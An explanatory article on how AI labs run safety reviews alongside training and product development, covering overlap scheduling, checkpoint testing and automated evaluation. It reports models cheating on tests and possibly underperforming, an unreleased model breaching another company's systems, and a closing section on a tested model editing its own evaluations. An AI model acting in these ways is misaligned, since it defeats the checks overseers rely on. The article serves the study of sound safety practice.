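# Running safety reviews and product development in parallel at AI labs

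## What safety review covers and where it falls in a release schedule

Before releasing a new model, AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind carry out a safety review, which consists of the tests, written assessments and sign-offs they use to judge whether the model is safe enough for its next use. Testers check, among other things, whether the model helps people build weapons or attack computer systems, and whether it acts against its operators' instructions. The review can take months, and for much of that time other teams may still be training the model, building products on it or preparing its launch. Working in parallel brings the launch forward, but testers then spend part of their time on a model that is still changing.

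### From training to launch

A model's development begins with pre-training, in which it learns statistical patterns from very large collections of text, images and sound. Safety work starts with this data. For GPT-4o, a model that takes in and produces speech as well as text, OpenAI filtered out material such as child sexual abuse imagery and hazardous information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). A system card is the report a lab publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Filtering has limits, and OpenAI found that most effective testing comes after pre-training, because many harms depend on context. During training, engineers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, and testers can examine one while training continues from it.

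Fine-tuning, also called post-training, turns the pre-trained model into a usable assistant. Much of it relies on reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program rates the model's outputs and training pushes the model towards higher scores. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a Safeguards team discusses with the fine-tuning teams which behaviours the model should and should not show. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when tests find harmful outputs, the teams can change the scoring program or rewrite the standing instructions given to the deployed model. The fine-tuners therefore need clear reports of failures while they can still retrain. Testers need checkpoints recent enough that the failures they find are still present in the current model.

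The two main forms of testing are evaluations and red teaming. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke a total of 45 languages.

These testers depend on more of the lab than anyone else does. Security engineers must build them computing environments secure enough to run a dangerous model. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI raised its security requirements. It left many workloads for Astra, its next model, paused until engineers had upgraded their environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that only some of Astra's training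 and evaluations met the new standard at that point. Outside assessors need still more from the lab. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI's agreements with four evaluation organisations let them receive checkpoints, source code and training data, and talk with the responsible engineers.

Testers also need a realistic picture of use from the product side. OpenAI researchers took about 1.3 million anonymised conversations between users and earlier models and had newer models write the next reply. Where the rate of some misbehaviour changed markedly between versions, this method predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for standard tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. OpenAI was studying its own models, and for three of the four, the researchers already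 had the real-world results. Even so, the method shows why testers need data on real use as well as a checkpoint.

Findings then go to the engineers who build safeguards, which limit harm from a model through refusal training, filters, access limits and monitoring. During tests, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the voice of the person speaking to it, so OpenAI's engineers built a filter that checks the model's speech against a list of approved voices as it speaks and cuts off anything that does not match. To build the filter, they needed examples of the failure from testers and information from product engineers about how the finished service would deliver the sound.

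Product integration connects the model to apps, tools and customers' accounts. The engineers who do this want a model whose behaviour has stopped changing, but the product can create risks that the model alone doesn't have. When testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, Anthropic added new detection methods, a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts, and protection against hidden instructions in the material the model reads.

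A release candidate is the version of a model that a lab intends to launch unless a test turns up a reason not to. It has to pass a release gate, a decision point with stated conditions. For this decision, OpenAI prepares a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. OpenAI explained in April 2025 that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The launch team needs leadership's decision and a finished system card before it can confidently commit to a date.

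### Two schedules for the same release

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose fine-tuning takes eight weeks, and safety review and product work take six weeks each.

| Task | Time needed | One task after another | Tasks in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8 weeks | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 1–8 |
| Safety review | 6 weeks | Weeks 9–14 | Weeks 7–12 |
| Product work | 6 weeks | Weeks 15–20 | Weeks 7–12 |
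| Earliest launch | | End of week 20 | End of week 12 |

In the 20-week plan, testers receive a finished model, and product engineers receive a model that has passed review. In the 12-week plan, testers spend two weeks on checkpoints and four on the release candidate, while product engineers build against a checkpoint and later swap in the candidate. The shorter plan relies on overlap, which means starting a task before the one it depends on is finished, without reducing the work done. The launch still waits for the sign-off. This saves eight weeks only if what testers learn from the checkpoints still holds for the release candidate.

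### What review can overlap with

Review can run alongside training, alongside product engineering, or alongside public use, and the GPT-4o release contained some of each. OpenAI gave outside red teamers access from early March to late June 2024, in four phases:

- Ten people tested early checkpoints still in development.
- Thirty people tested checkpoints with early safeguards.
- Sixty-five people tested later checkpoints and candidates for release.
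- Sixty-five people tested the final candidates through the iPhone app.

The early phases overlap with training and are valuable because developers can still change the model, as OpenAI did. In a safety update for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had turned weaknesses in earlier checkpoints into evaluations for later ones. The share of cases in which the model correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice rose from 83 percent in an early version to 98 percent in the deployed one. The system card does not separate the effect of the red teaming from other work on the model.

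Besides saving time, reviewing a model during training matters because a sufficiently capable model can do harm before launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published policy on the safeguards each level of capability requires, calls for safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level and during development for one at the "Critical" level, regardless of release plans. OpenAI began rewriting that policy in 2026 and said that it was building safeguards in earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Such a review runs alongside training but can also stop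 it, so it may lengthen the schedule. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence throughout training slows its releases, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

In the last phase of GPT-4o red teaming, safety review overlapped with product engineering. Red teamers held real-time conversations through the app, so a working version had to exist before their review ended. If the review had to finish before product work began, they could not have found faults that appear only in the product.

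OpenAI released GPT-4o in parts, and the review of one part continued after the public had another. The research organisation Epoch AI dates the model's publication to May 13, 2024, about six weeks before the red teaming ended. The system card deals mainly with speech, and the advanced voice feature was still in a limited trial when OpenAI published the card in August. Some review has no natural end before launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats influence operations as a risk that monitoring after deployment may address better than testing beforehand. This fits the company's wider practice of iterative deployment, in which it releases systems in steps and improves safeguards based on what it learns from their use.

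Because of these differences, a rule that "review must finish first" is incomplete unless it specifies what review must finish before. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, notes that a compulsory waiting period could block public release, use by the lab's own staff, or the training of later checkpoints. The waiting period could start at the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that sufficiently resembles the version the lab deploys. Depending on these choices, the same schedule could satisfy or break the rule.

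### Overlap and compression

Compression means giving a task less time or fewer people than it was expected to need. It can happen even when review and product work don't overlap. For example, a lab compresses its review if it finishes training, stops all product work, and then gives its testers three days for a three-week job.

A fixed launch date usually links the two. Suppose that fine-tuning in the 12-week plan above overruns by three weeks, so the release candidate arrives at the end of week 11. Testers had planned to spend four weeks with it. If the lab moves the launch to the end of week 15, they still get four weeks, and safety review and product development still overlap. If the lab keeps the original date, they get one week. The same overrun would also disrupt the 20-week plan, but there the testers and product engineers could share the lost time. In the parallel plan, the product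 engineers have been building since week 7, so most of the lost time comes out of the tests that had to wait for the candidate.

The damage is hard to see from outside, because the lab can truthfully report that testing ran from week 7 until launch whether the schedule was sound or spoiled. A useful report would include how long testers planned to have with the release candidate and how long they actually had.

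A test window, the time between testers receiving a model and the date their findings are due, can be short without the review having been compressed. In May 2024 OpenAI committed to adding time for safety testing before major launches. Its April 2025 framework put more weight on automated tests that could keep pace with rapid development cycles, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. The review has shrunk if automation replaces slow expert work that nothing else covers, but not if it does the same checking in fewer days.

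### Why labs want short schedules

Leading models are usually overtaken within months. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days from its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. By June 2026 Epoch AI had counted 17 leading models since GPT-4, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. At that median, a lab that holds back a finished model for four weeks of review gives up more than half the time it might expect to lead. Epoch AI published the comparison in *The Epoch Brief* in July 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interpreted it as a sign of much fiercer competition but acknowledged that GPT-4 was an outlier.

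But the seven weeks overstate the threat from rivals. Epoch ranks models rather than companies, so a lab's new model can displace its own older one. The release dates show that OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place to o1, and GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro. Any rise in score also counts as a change at the top, even GPT-5 Pro's 150.5 against GPT-5's 150.0, which is far inside the margin of error. The index also doesn't measure revenue, and a company may keep its customers after losing first place.

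Release dates show the pace more directly. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.4 twelve weeks later and GPT-5.5 seven weeks after that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 between February and May 2026, at intervals of ten weeks and then six. Red-teaming for GPT-4o took nearly four months, longer than any of these gaps. Some of these releases may have been modest updates that needed less testing. For the others, the lab must either start reviewing each model before launching the previous one or finish the review faster.

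In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (quoted in ITPro). This is one side's allegation, and it concerns the company's general priorities rather than the timing of any particular review.

### Where the evidence comes from

No lab is known to have published its full release schedule, with the dates on which each team started, received a model, reported and signed off. The GPT-4o system card comes closer than most documents, but it gives only the start and end of the red teaming as a whole, without dates for the separate phases or planned durations to compare with the actual ones.

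Company posts are often vaguer. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international disclosure scheme, OpenAI describes methods "spanning all stages of development". The passage contains no dates and repeats the 2024 system card almost word for word. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, at least separates the controls that apply during research, internal deployment (use by the lab's own staff or systems) and external deployment.

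Outside testers sometimes supply details that the labs leave out. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, charted Anthropic's unreleased models by the date on which most employees could use them. *If it's not safe for the public*, a forum post by Brinton arguing against such internal use, reproduces the chart. The press adds accounts from employees, many of them unnamed, who may have seen only their own part of a release. Anyone who wants to know how a lab timed its review has to piece the schedule together from these sources. They most often omit the planned length of the tests, which would show whether the lab ran them alongside development or shortened them.

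## How overlapping tasks shortens a schedule and what it costs

Manufacturers ran tasks in parallel long before AI labs did. A phone maker may order moulds while its engineers are still designing the casing, accepting that a late change will mean cutting the moulds again. Since the 1990s, operations management researchers have developed mathematical theories of when overlapping tasks is worthwhile. They studied phones, engines and roads, so their numbers don't apply to AI labs, but much of their reasoning does.

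*A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997) warns that careless overlap can raise effort and cost and make the product worse. It uses cases from the development of electronic pagers and car doors to work out which kinds of overlap suit which pairs of tasks. It considers the once-common advice to overlap tasks as much as possible too simple.

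Two years later, Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, noted that very few industry studies had statistically confirmed that overlap speeds projects up. They analysed 140 completed projects from the global electronics industry and concluded that projects benefit more from overlap if they can resolve uncertainty early. They measured completion time, so their results don't show whether the faster projects produced worse or less safe products.

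### How early results settle, and how much rework a change causes

Krishnan and colleagues' theory uses two quantities. Evolution is how early the first task's output settles into its final form. It is fast if most changes come near the start of the task and slow if they come near the end. Sensitivity is how much rework the second task needs when that output changes.

Small changes can cause a lot of rework. Lin, in *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development*, describes the back of a mobile phone with two slots, which designers specify with four dimensions. Changing any of three dimensions affects one slot in the mould, but changing the fourth spoils both. Bogus, Molenaar and Diekmann (2006), in *Strategies for overlapping dependent design activities*, interviewed designers of roads, water treatment plants and building systems. They describe sensitivity as high when a design is close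 to some limit, depends on one key input, or is so interconnected that designers can't isolate a change. They also summarise Krishnan and colleagues' advice for each combination of the two quantities:

| First task's output | Rework when it changes | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Settles early | Little | Share early results and finalise them early |
| Settles early | Much | Finalise the output early, then pass it on |
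| Settles late | Little | Start from early results and revise as they change |
| Settles late | Much | Split the tasks into smaller parts if possible, because overlap helps least here |

An AI release involves at least two such pairs of tasks. The first is training followed by testing. If testing starts before training ends, the model can still change, and the testers have to redo some of their work. They may need to repeat only a few tests if the checkpoint they tested already behaves almost like the release candidate, but they may need to repeat most of them if engineers later add another round of reinforcement learning.

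In the second pair, testing comes before product work, so the test findings are the unsettled output and the product engineers do the rework. If testers find that the model obeys hidden instructions on web pages, engineers might have to redesign a product that browses the web for its users, while a finding that the model phrases its refusals badly would hardly affect an app.

Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2017) explain in *A method for improving overlapping of testing and design* that a designer gradually narrows a range of values, whereas a test reveals a value that may lie outside the range anyone expected. They interviewed eight engineers at a British maker of diesel engines. One of the company's tests heats and cools an engine at least 8,500 times over about 1,000 hours and occupies a test bed for eight weeks. The engineers expected no significant results in the first 28 days and most of the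 wear in the second half. They advised against starting the redesign before day 28, and even then allowed for up to 14 days of rework.

For such a test, a clean result after three weeks is weak evidence that the engine will pass. The same may be true of red teaming if the worst failures appear only after weeks of attempts. An automated evaluation that finishes overnight gives product engineers stronger evidence to work from, at least about the behaviour it measures.

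### A worked schedule

Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests on a release candidate take 20 days, fixes take 10 and product integration takes 25. Done one after another, they take 55 days. If product integration starts on the same day as testing, it finishes on day 25 and the fixes finish on day 30, so the lab can launch 25 days sooner without cutting any tests.

Now suppose there is a probability *p* that the tests turn up a problem that forces 40 days of product rework once the fixes are ready. The rework takes longer than the original 25 days because engineers must also undo what they built. The expected time is then:

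30 + 40*p* days

Overlap saves time on average while this is less than 55 days, which means while *p* is below 25/40, or 0.625.

If *p* is 0.3, the expected time is 42 days, but seven in ten releases take 30 days and the other three take 70, which is 15 days longer than doing the tasks in sequence. A lab that promises a launch on day 30 will therefore have to choose, three times in ten, between launching 40 days late and skipping the rework.

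The amount of rework matters as much as its probability. If a finding required only 10 days of rework, the parallel plan would take at most 40 days, so it would save time even if every release needed the rework.

The lab could also start product work part of the way through testing. If product engineers wait until the tests end on day 20, they can design around the findings while other engineers make the fixes. The product then launches on day 45, with no rework if the fixes go as expected. Starting on the first day leads to an earlier launch on average only if *p* is below 15/40, or 0.375. A five-day wait for the first results wouldn't delay the launch at all, because integration takes only 25 of the 30 days.

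According to Tahera and colleagues, when the second task finishes last, overlap saves time if the first task's head start plus the rework is shorter than the first task. They also simulated a series of engine tests 10,000 times, using made-up durations. In sequence, the tests took about 29 days on average. With overlap and a 30 percent chance of rework at each overlapped step, 73 percent of the runs finished within 25 days. Cutting that chance to 20 percent raised the share to 81 percent.

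Rework alone is no reason to reject overlapping tasks. *The cost of speed* (Meier, Browning and colleagues, 2015) found that no single way of scheduling work is best in every situation, but that an aggressive approach that causes rework may often be worth its added cost.

### When the model arrives late

Suppose the release candidate arrives 10 days late. Product engineers have already started on an earlier checkpoint, and the lab keeps the launch on day 30. That leaves 20 days for 30 days of tests and fixes. Running every test would take all 20 days, and reserving 10 days for fixes would leave testers time for only half their work.

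Moving the launch to day 40 would undo this compression, but the lab would still finish 15 days sooner than under the original sequential plan.

At the diesel engine company, a late start seldom shortened a test, because a 1,000-hour test has to run for 1,000 hours. The test ran past the formal review at the end of its stage, and engineers had to begin the next design without the final results because they needed to order parts that took a long time to arrive. Much of the company's overlap came from these overruns rather than from a plan. Red teaming has no such minimum length. A team can write its report after 10 days instead of 20, so a delay at an AI lab can lead to less testing rather than more overlap.

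In *Performance of Coupled Product Development Activities with a Deadline*, Joglekar, Yassine and colleagues analysed projects with a fixed deadline, where quality varies instead of duration. They measure quality by how well the product meets its requirements, for example by the number of bugs engineers remove from a software release. In their equations, work on one task improves its own result but worsens the other's by some fraction, because changes in one create rework in the other. They prove that managers get the highest total quality by giving time to whichever task adds more to it, provided that neither task falls below a minimum.

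In an AI release, managers can usually see a new product feature more easily than a reduction in risk. If they assign spare days based only on the gains they can see, they will give those days to the product until testing falls to the required minimum. The amount of testing then depends on how demanding a minimum the lab's release gate sets.

### The case for testing early

Overlap can also help safety, because testing starts sooner. Tahera and colleagues note that standard development plans put most testing near the end. In a paper on managing development projects, Laura Black warns of "systematic underinvestment in early problem identification".

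*Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows* (2026) reports a survey of teams in the European Rover Challenge, a robotics competition. Many teams estimated that they spent 20 to 40 percent of their time revisiting earlier work. The rework loop they reported most often was between testing and integration (60.6 percent), followed by the one from testing back to design (48.1 percent). The teams often discovered mismatched parts and mistaken assumptions late. These estimates give some idea of how much rework overlapping tasks can cause, but the survey did not separate that rework from other rework.

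In the worked schedule, reworking 25 days of product work takes 40 days, or 1.6 days for each day of work. At that rate, if testers find the problem on day 5 and product engineers can change course at once, the rework takes eight days and the engineers finish on day 33 instead of day 70. A lab that overlaps the two tasks should therefore start with the tests whose failure would change the product most.

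Finding a problem early also gives engineers more ways to fix it, because they can still retrain the model. Just before launch, they may only have time to add a filter. But an early pass is less useful than an early failure, because later training can change the model's behaviour and some faults take a long time to show.

Labs can reduce the cost of late findings as well. Bogus and colleagues describe several methods from construction and manufacturing that have plausible equivalents at an AI lab:

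- Road engineers size drainage pipes on cautious assumptions before the rest of the design is final. A lab could likewise build its product to work with the strictest safeguards it might need and relax them if the tests go well.
- Toyota's engineers carried several possible designs forward and narrowed them down as results came in. A lab could prepare versions of a product with and without a risky feature, at the cost of some wasted work.
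- Project managers can split a task into parts. Engineers could finish billing and account pages during testing but leave the model's access to users' email until the relevant results are in.

Bogus and colleagues also list limiting the number of design rounds, which makes results available sooner. In a safety review, that would mean fewer rounds of testing and fixing. The product engineers would get their answer earlier because the testers had done less, so this method is compression.

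### What the calculation leaves out

The expression 30 + 40*p* assumes that coordination between the teams takes no time. Loch and Terwiesch (1998), in *Communication and Uncertainty in Concurrent Engineering*, point out that communication reduces rework but also takes time. Lin simulated a phone project with designers in Shanghai and mould makers in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 kilometres apart. When the teams coordinated changes quickly, it was best to start the moulds as soon as the first information was available. When they coordinated more slowly, it was best to start on day 16, and starting earlier made the whole project longer. Lin took the inputs from interviews about a single project, so the exact day matters less than the finding that more overlap can delay the finish.

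Teams can also lose track of how far along they are. *Information hiding in product development*, by Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues, shows that when teams exchange information at different times, the same problems keep returning and the project swings between being on schedule and falling behind. *Project Dynamics and Emergent Complexity* (2011) quotes a development manager at a car maker as saying "We just churn and chase our tails" until someone admits that the launch date is out of reach.

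A more serious omission is that *p* depends on how thoroughly the testers look. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the model has a serious fault, and that testers would find it 80 percent of the time. Then *p* is 0.4, the expected time is 46 days, and there is a 10 percent chance that the lab launches with an undiscovered fault. If weaker tests would find the fault only 40 percent of the time, *p* is 0.2 and the expected time is 38 days. The weaker tests shorten the expected schedule by eight days but triple the chance of launching with an undiscovered fault, to 30 percent.

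The calculation leaves out the people whom that fault might harm. Joglekar and colleagues reviewed earlier theories and found that researchers had mainly tried to minimise development time or improve the product. One theory included the cost of releasing a product too soon, but only as profit lost through unsatisfied customers. A criminal could use a model to empty the bank account of someone who was never the lab's customer. A lab can therefore use the threshold of 0.625 to tell which schedule is shorter on average, but a lab that also counted harm to outsiders might accept a much longer one.

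Overlap doesn't by itself add to that harm. If testers do the same tests and the lab acts on every finding, the parallel plan releases no more faults than the sequential one. But acting on a serious finding in the parallel plan means 40 days of rework for the product engineers, who in the sequential plan wouldn't have started yet. That rework gives a manager who wants to keep the launch date a reason to argue that the finding isn't serious.

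## Which version testers examine and how long they have

Testing a checkpoint saves time only if the results still apply to the version the lab releases. In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and later published a dated log of what it had received. METR got an early checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11 it learned that the November 7 checkpoint was the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14.

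METR produced its main results after the warning. Its staff could repeat the tests quickly because software runs most of them. A trial in which volunteers plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help would have taken much longer to repeat.

### What carries over from a checkpoint

Testers can use an early checkpoint to find faults in their own tests before a release candidate exists, and that work stays useful however much the model changes. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's staff read an earlier checkpoint's failed attempts and found seven tasks that were unclear or required tools the model didn't have. Leaving those tasks out raised a later checkpoint's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

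Scores are less likely to carry over from one version to another. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, which it calls snapshots, as well as the release candidate for the model, which came out in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), some snapshots did better on tests about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, while others did better on tests of hacking or working without supervision. A lab that tested only one snapshot could therefore have overestimated one danger and underestimated another.

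Later safety training and the settings in which people use a model can also change how often it refuses harmful requests. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was more likely to comply with harmful requests when testers turned off its extended reasoning and set it to low effort. In a small pilot, testers let the model operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard, and it used a spreadsheet to write instructions for making mustard gas. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse in this pilot that were rare or absent in text conversations. A test result may therefore not apply to the finished product, even if the model hasn't changed since the test.

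### How labs allow for later changes

The simplest remedy is to test the release candidate again. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6, and it also kept the highest score that any snapshot had reached on its tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab becomes concerned at a score of 60:

| Version | Biology score | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 62 | 48 |
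| Later snapshot | 55 | 61 |
| Release candidate | 58 | 57 |
| Scores the lab uses | 62 | 61 |

The release candidate's scores alone would cause no concern, but the lab treats the model as having reached 60 in both subjects. This is cautious, because the candidate's lower scores may come from chance variation in testing, or from training that hid an ability without removing it. However, the lab may then apply safeguards that the released version doesn't need.

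Using the highest score from any snapshot is cautious only where a higher score means more danger. If an early snapshot refused 99 percent of harmful requests and the release candidate refused 93 percent, using the higher figure would hide the decline. Old scores also can't show an ability that first appears in the last round of training, so the lab still has to test the candidate.

Another remedy is to leave a safety margin large enough to cover later development, as METR did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing and a plausible range for the new model's horizon. It assumed that OpenAI could have had an equally capable model in-house 60 days earlier, then projected combinations of growth rate and starting horizon forward to April 2026. It took a figure near the top of the resulting range, 13 hours 25 minutes, as the worst case.

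METR then concluded that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would probably not speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on its own outside human control. This conclusion therefore covers models somewhat more capable than the one METR tested, but METR acknowledged that it doesn't cover a sudden breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power.

If a model refuses to write a dangerous protocol, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one. Anthropic therefore also tests "helpful-only" versions, from which it has removed safeguards and other training against harm. These give a better idea of what a criminal could obtain by getting around the refusals, but they can't show how hard that would be, so testers need the protected version too. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and what METR (2026) calls a "railfree" version,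 apparently one without the usual guardrails.

### What labs disclose about the versions

The Opus 4.6 system card says that its results are for the final snapshot unless otherwise stated. Many of the dangerous-capability results instead come from whichever snapshot scored highest. These results are useful as an upper estimate, but the released model may not have achieved them. Its description of the process mentions "multiple" snapshots but doesn't give the number or the dates on which Anthropic tested them.

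OpenAI's GPT-4o system card gave the stage of development that each group of red teamers saw. The GPT-4.5 system card disclosed that METR had received an earlier checkpoint a week before release. METR noted that OpenAI also gave it some technical information and part of OpenAI's own test results. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives more detail about timing than either card, because it dates each delivery and records a mistake.

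Government testers have also sometimes given little detail about which version they tested. The American and British governments' AI testing institutes described the model they tested as "a version of" OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). To judge whether such a result applies to the public model, readers need to know how much training followed the test and, ideally, how the tested and public versions scored on the same questions.

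### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Concerns about testing time and about which versions are tested became public together in April 2025, days before OpenAI released o3. The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough tests, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) identifies the eight as OpenAI staff or outside testers, who said they would normally have had several months.

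GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester who called the new approach "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

The sources also objected to what OpenAI was testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then kept developing. Another complaint was about fine-tuned tests, in which a lab trains a model on specialised material, such as biology data, to find out how dangerous a determined user could make it. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

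OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said no standard required fine-tuning, and that the company followed best practice and documented what it did.

The complaint that testers had days instead of months is about compressed testing time. The complaint that they examined checkpoints is about testing overlapping with development, and it would stand even if they had six months. OpenAI's reply about automation addresses only the first complaint, and its claim that the tested and released versions were nearly identical addresses only the second. The accounts of the report contain no figures for either claim, such as scores for both a tested checkpoint and the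 released model.

The story has eight sources, so it is unlikely to rest on one person's grievance, but comparing six months with days probably overstates how much testing was lost. Six months was the length of the whole testing programme, while "days" was the time given to particular staff and groups. OpenAI also had fewer ready-made tests for GPT-4 than for later models, and reusing a test takes less time than inventing one. But a more capable model can require new tests. Apart from tests of fine-tuned models, the accounts don't list which tests OpenAI shortened, automated or dropped.

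METR soon confirmed part of the complaint on the record. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds. A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

The scaffold's effect on a model's measured performance varies. On one of Anthropic's automated tests, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, well below the result with its usual scaffold, though it didn't have a perfect like-for-like comparison by the end of the assessment. Testers can't know in advance which scaffold will bring out a model's full ability, so those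 with only a few days may understate its capability.

### What automation speeds up

Automated evaluation saves the most time when testers want to run the same tests on many versions of a model. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) set the goal of automating the tests, analysis and reporting so that the company could test more often. Anthropic argued that planning its evaluations in advance helped it move faster.

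Much of this was routine by the time Anthropic tested Opus 4.6. An AI investigator, a helpful-only version of the older Claude Opus 4.5, conducted and scored about 2,400 investigations of the new model's behaviour. In each of two further audits, Anthropic launched 20 investigators at once, collected their findings, had a model propose 20 new lines of inquiry, and repeated this about 50 times. Each audit therefore included roughly 1,000 investigations, more than a small team of people could conduct in a few weeks.

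People still had to read the results, because an average score can't distinguish a model that rarely does something terrible from one that often does something mildly bad. Anthropic's staff reviewed high-scoring conversations and found that Opus 4.6 occasionally gave substantial help with making explosives when the request used scientific language. They also found that users could often trick it into writing hate-speech posts by claiming to need examples to train a filter.

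METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much human judgement can change a result. An automated monitor searched 385 test runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task, and flagged 27. METR's staff read those runs and decided that 14 were real cases of cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The monitor also flagged seven runs in which the model might have been underperforming on purpose, but staff rejected all seven.

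METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much with how it counted cheating that the measurement was nearly useless. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If METR left those attempts out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range of uncertainty from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. More computers could have produced more attempts, but someone would still have had to decide how to count the ones that involved cheating.

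Automated tests also become less useful as models approach the level that worries a lab. A low score can quickly rule out a danger, but a high score often leads to slower assessment. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100 percent on one of Anthropic's main hacking tests, so that test could no longer measure how much better the next model was. On automated AI research, the model's scores had roughly reached the point where Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out its next danger threshold. Anthropic relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None believed the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it might with sufficiently powerful supporting software.

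An uplift trial compares how well people complete a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for one, with and without a model's help. These trials are slow because researchers have to recruit participants, give them time to work, and have experts judge the results. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its own staff and outside participants. The outside participants used two preview versions of the model, one of them helpful-only, and some employees used another preview. The trials overlapped with development, so the findings applied to the released model only to the extent that the previews resembled it.

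Red teaming on nuclear weapons depends on specialists with access to classified information. Anthropic arranged for the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test Claude in a classified environment. A lab can't shorten this work just by buying more computing power.

OpenAI's defence in April 2025 is therefore plausible for established tests that software can run and score. It is much weaker for uplift trials, expert red teaming, and new tests for abilities that earlier models lacked.

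### A model that helps repair its own tests

Automation carries another risk when the model under test does some of the work. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for its own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful goals could use that access to alter the tests meant to detect those goals. Anthropic warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand while "development timelines remain compressed".

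Anthropic didn't think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have coherent, dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals. But that finding came partly from the evaluations in question. Other evidence was more independent, because the behavioural investigations used an older model and outside testers ran their own experiments.

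METR had tried to rule out a similar problem three months earlier. It asked OpenAI for several assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI stated that it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work. METR based its assessment partly on OpenAI's statements, which it had not verified.

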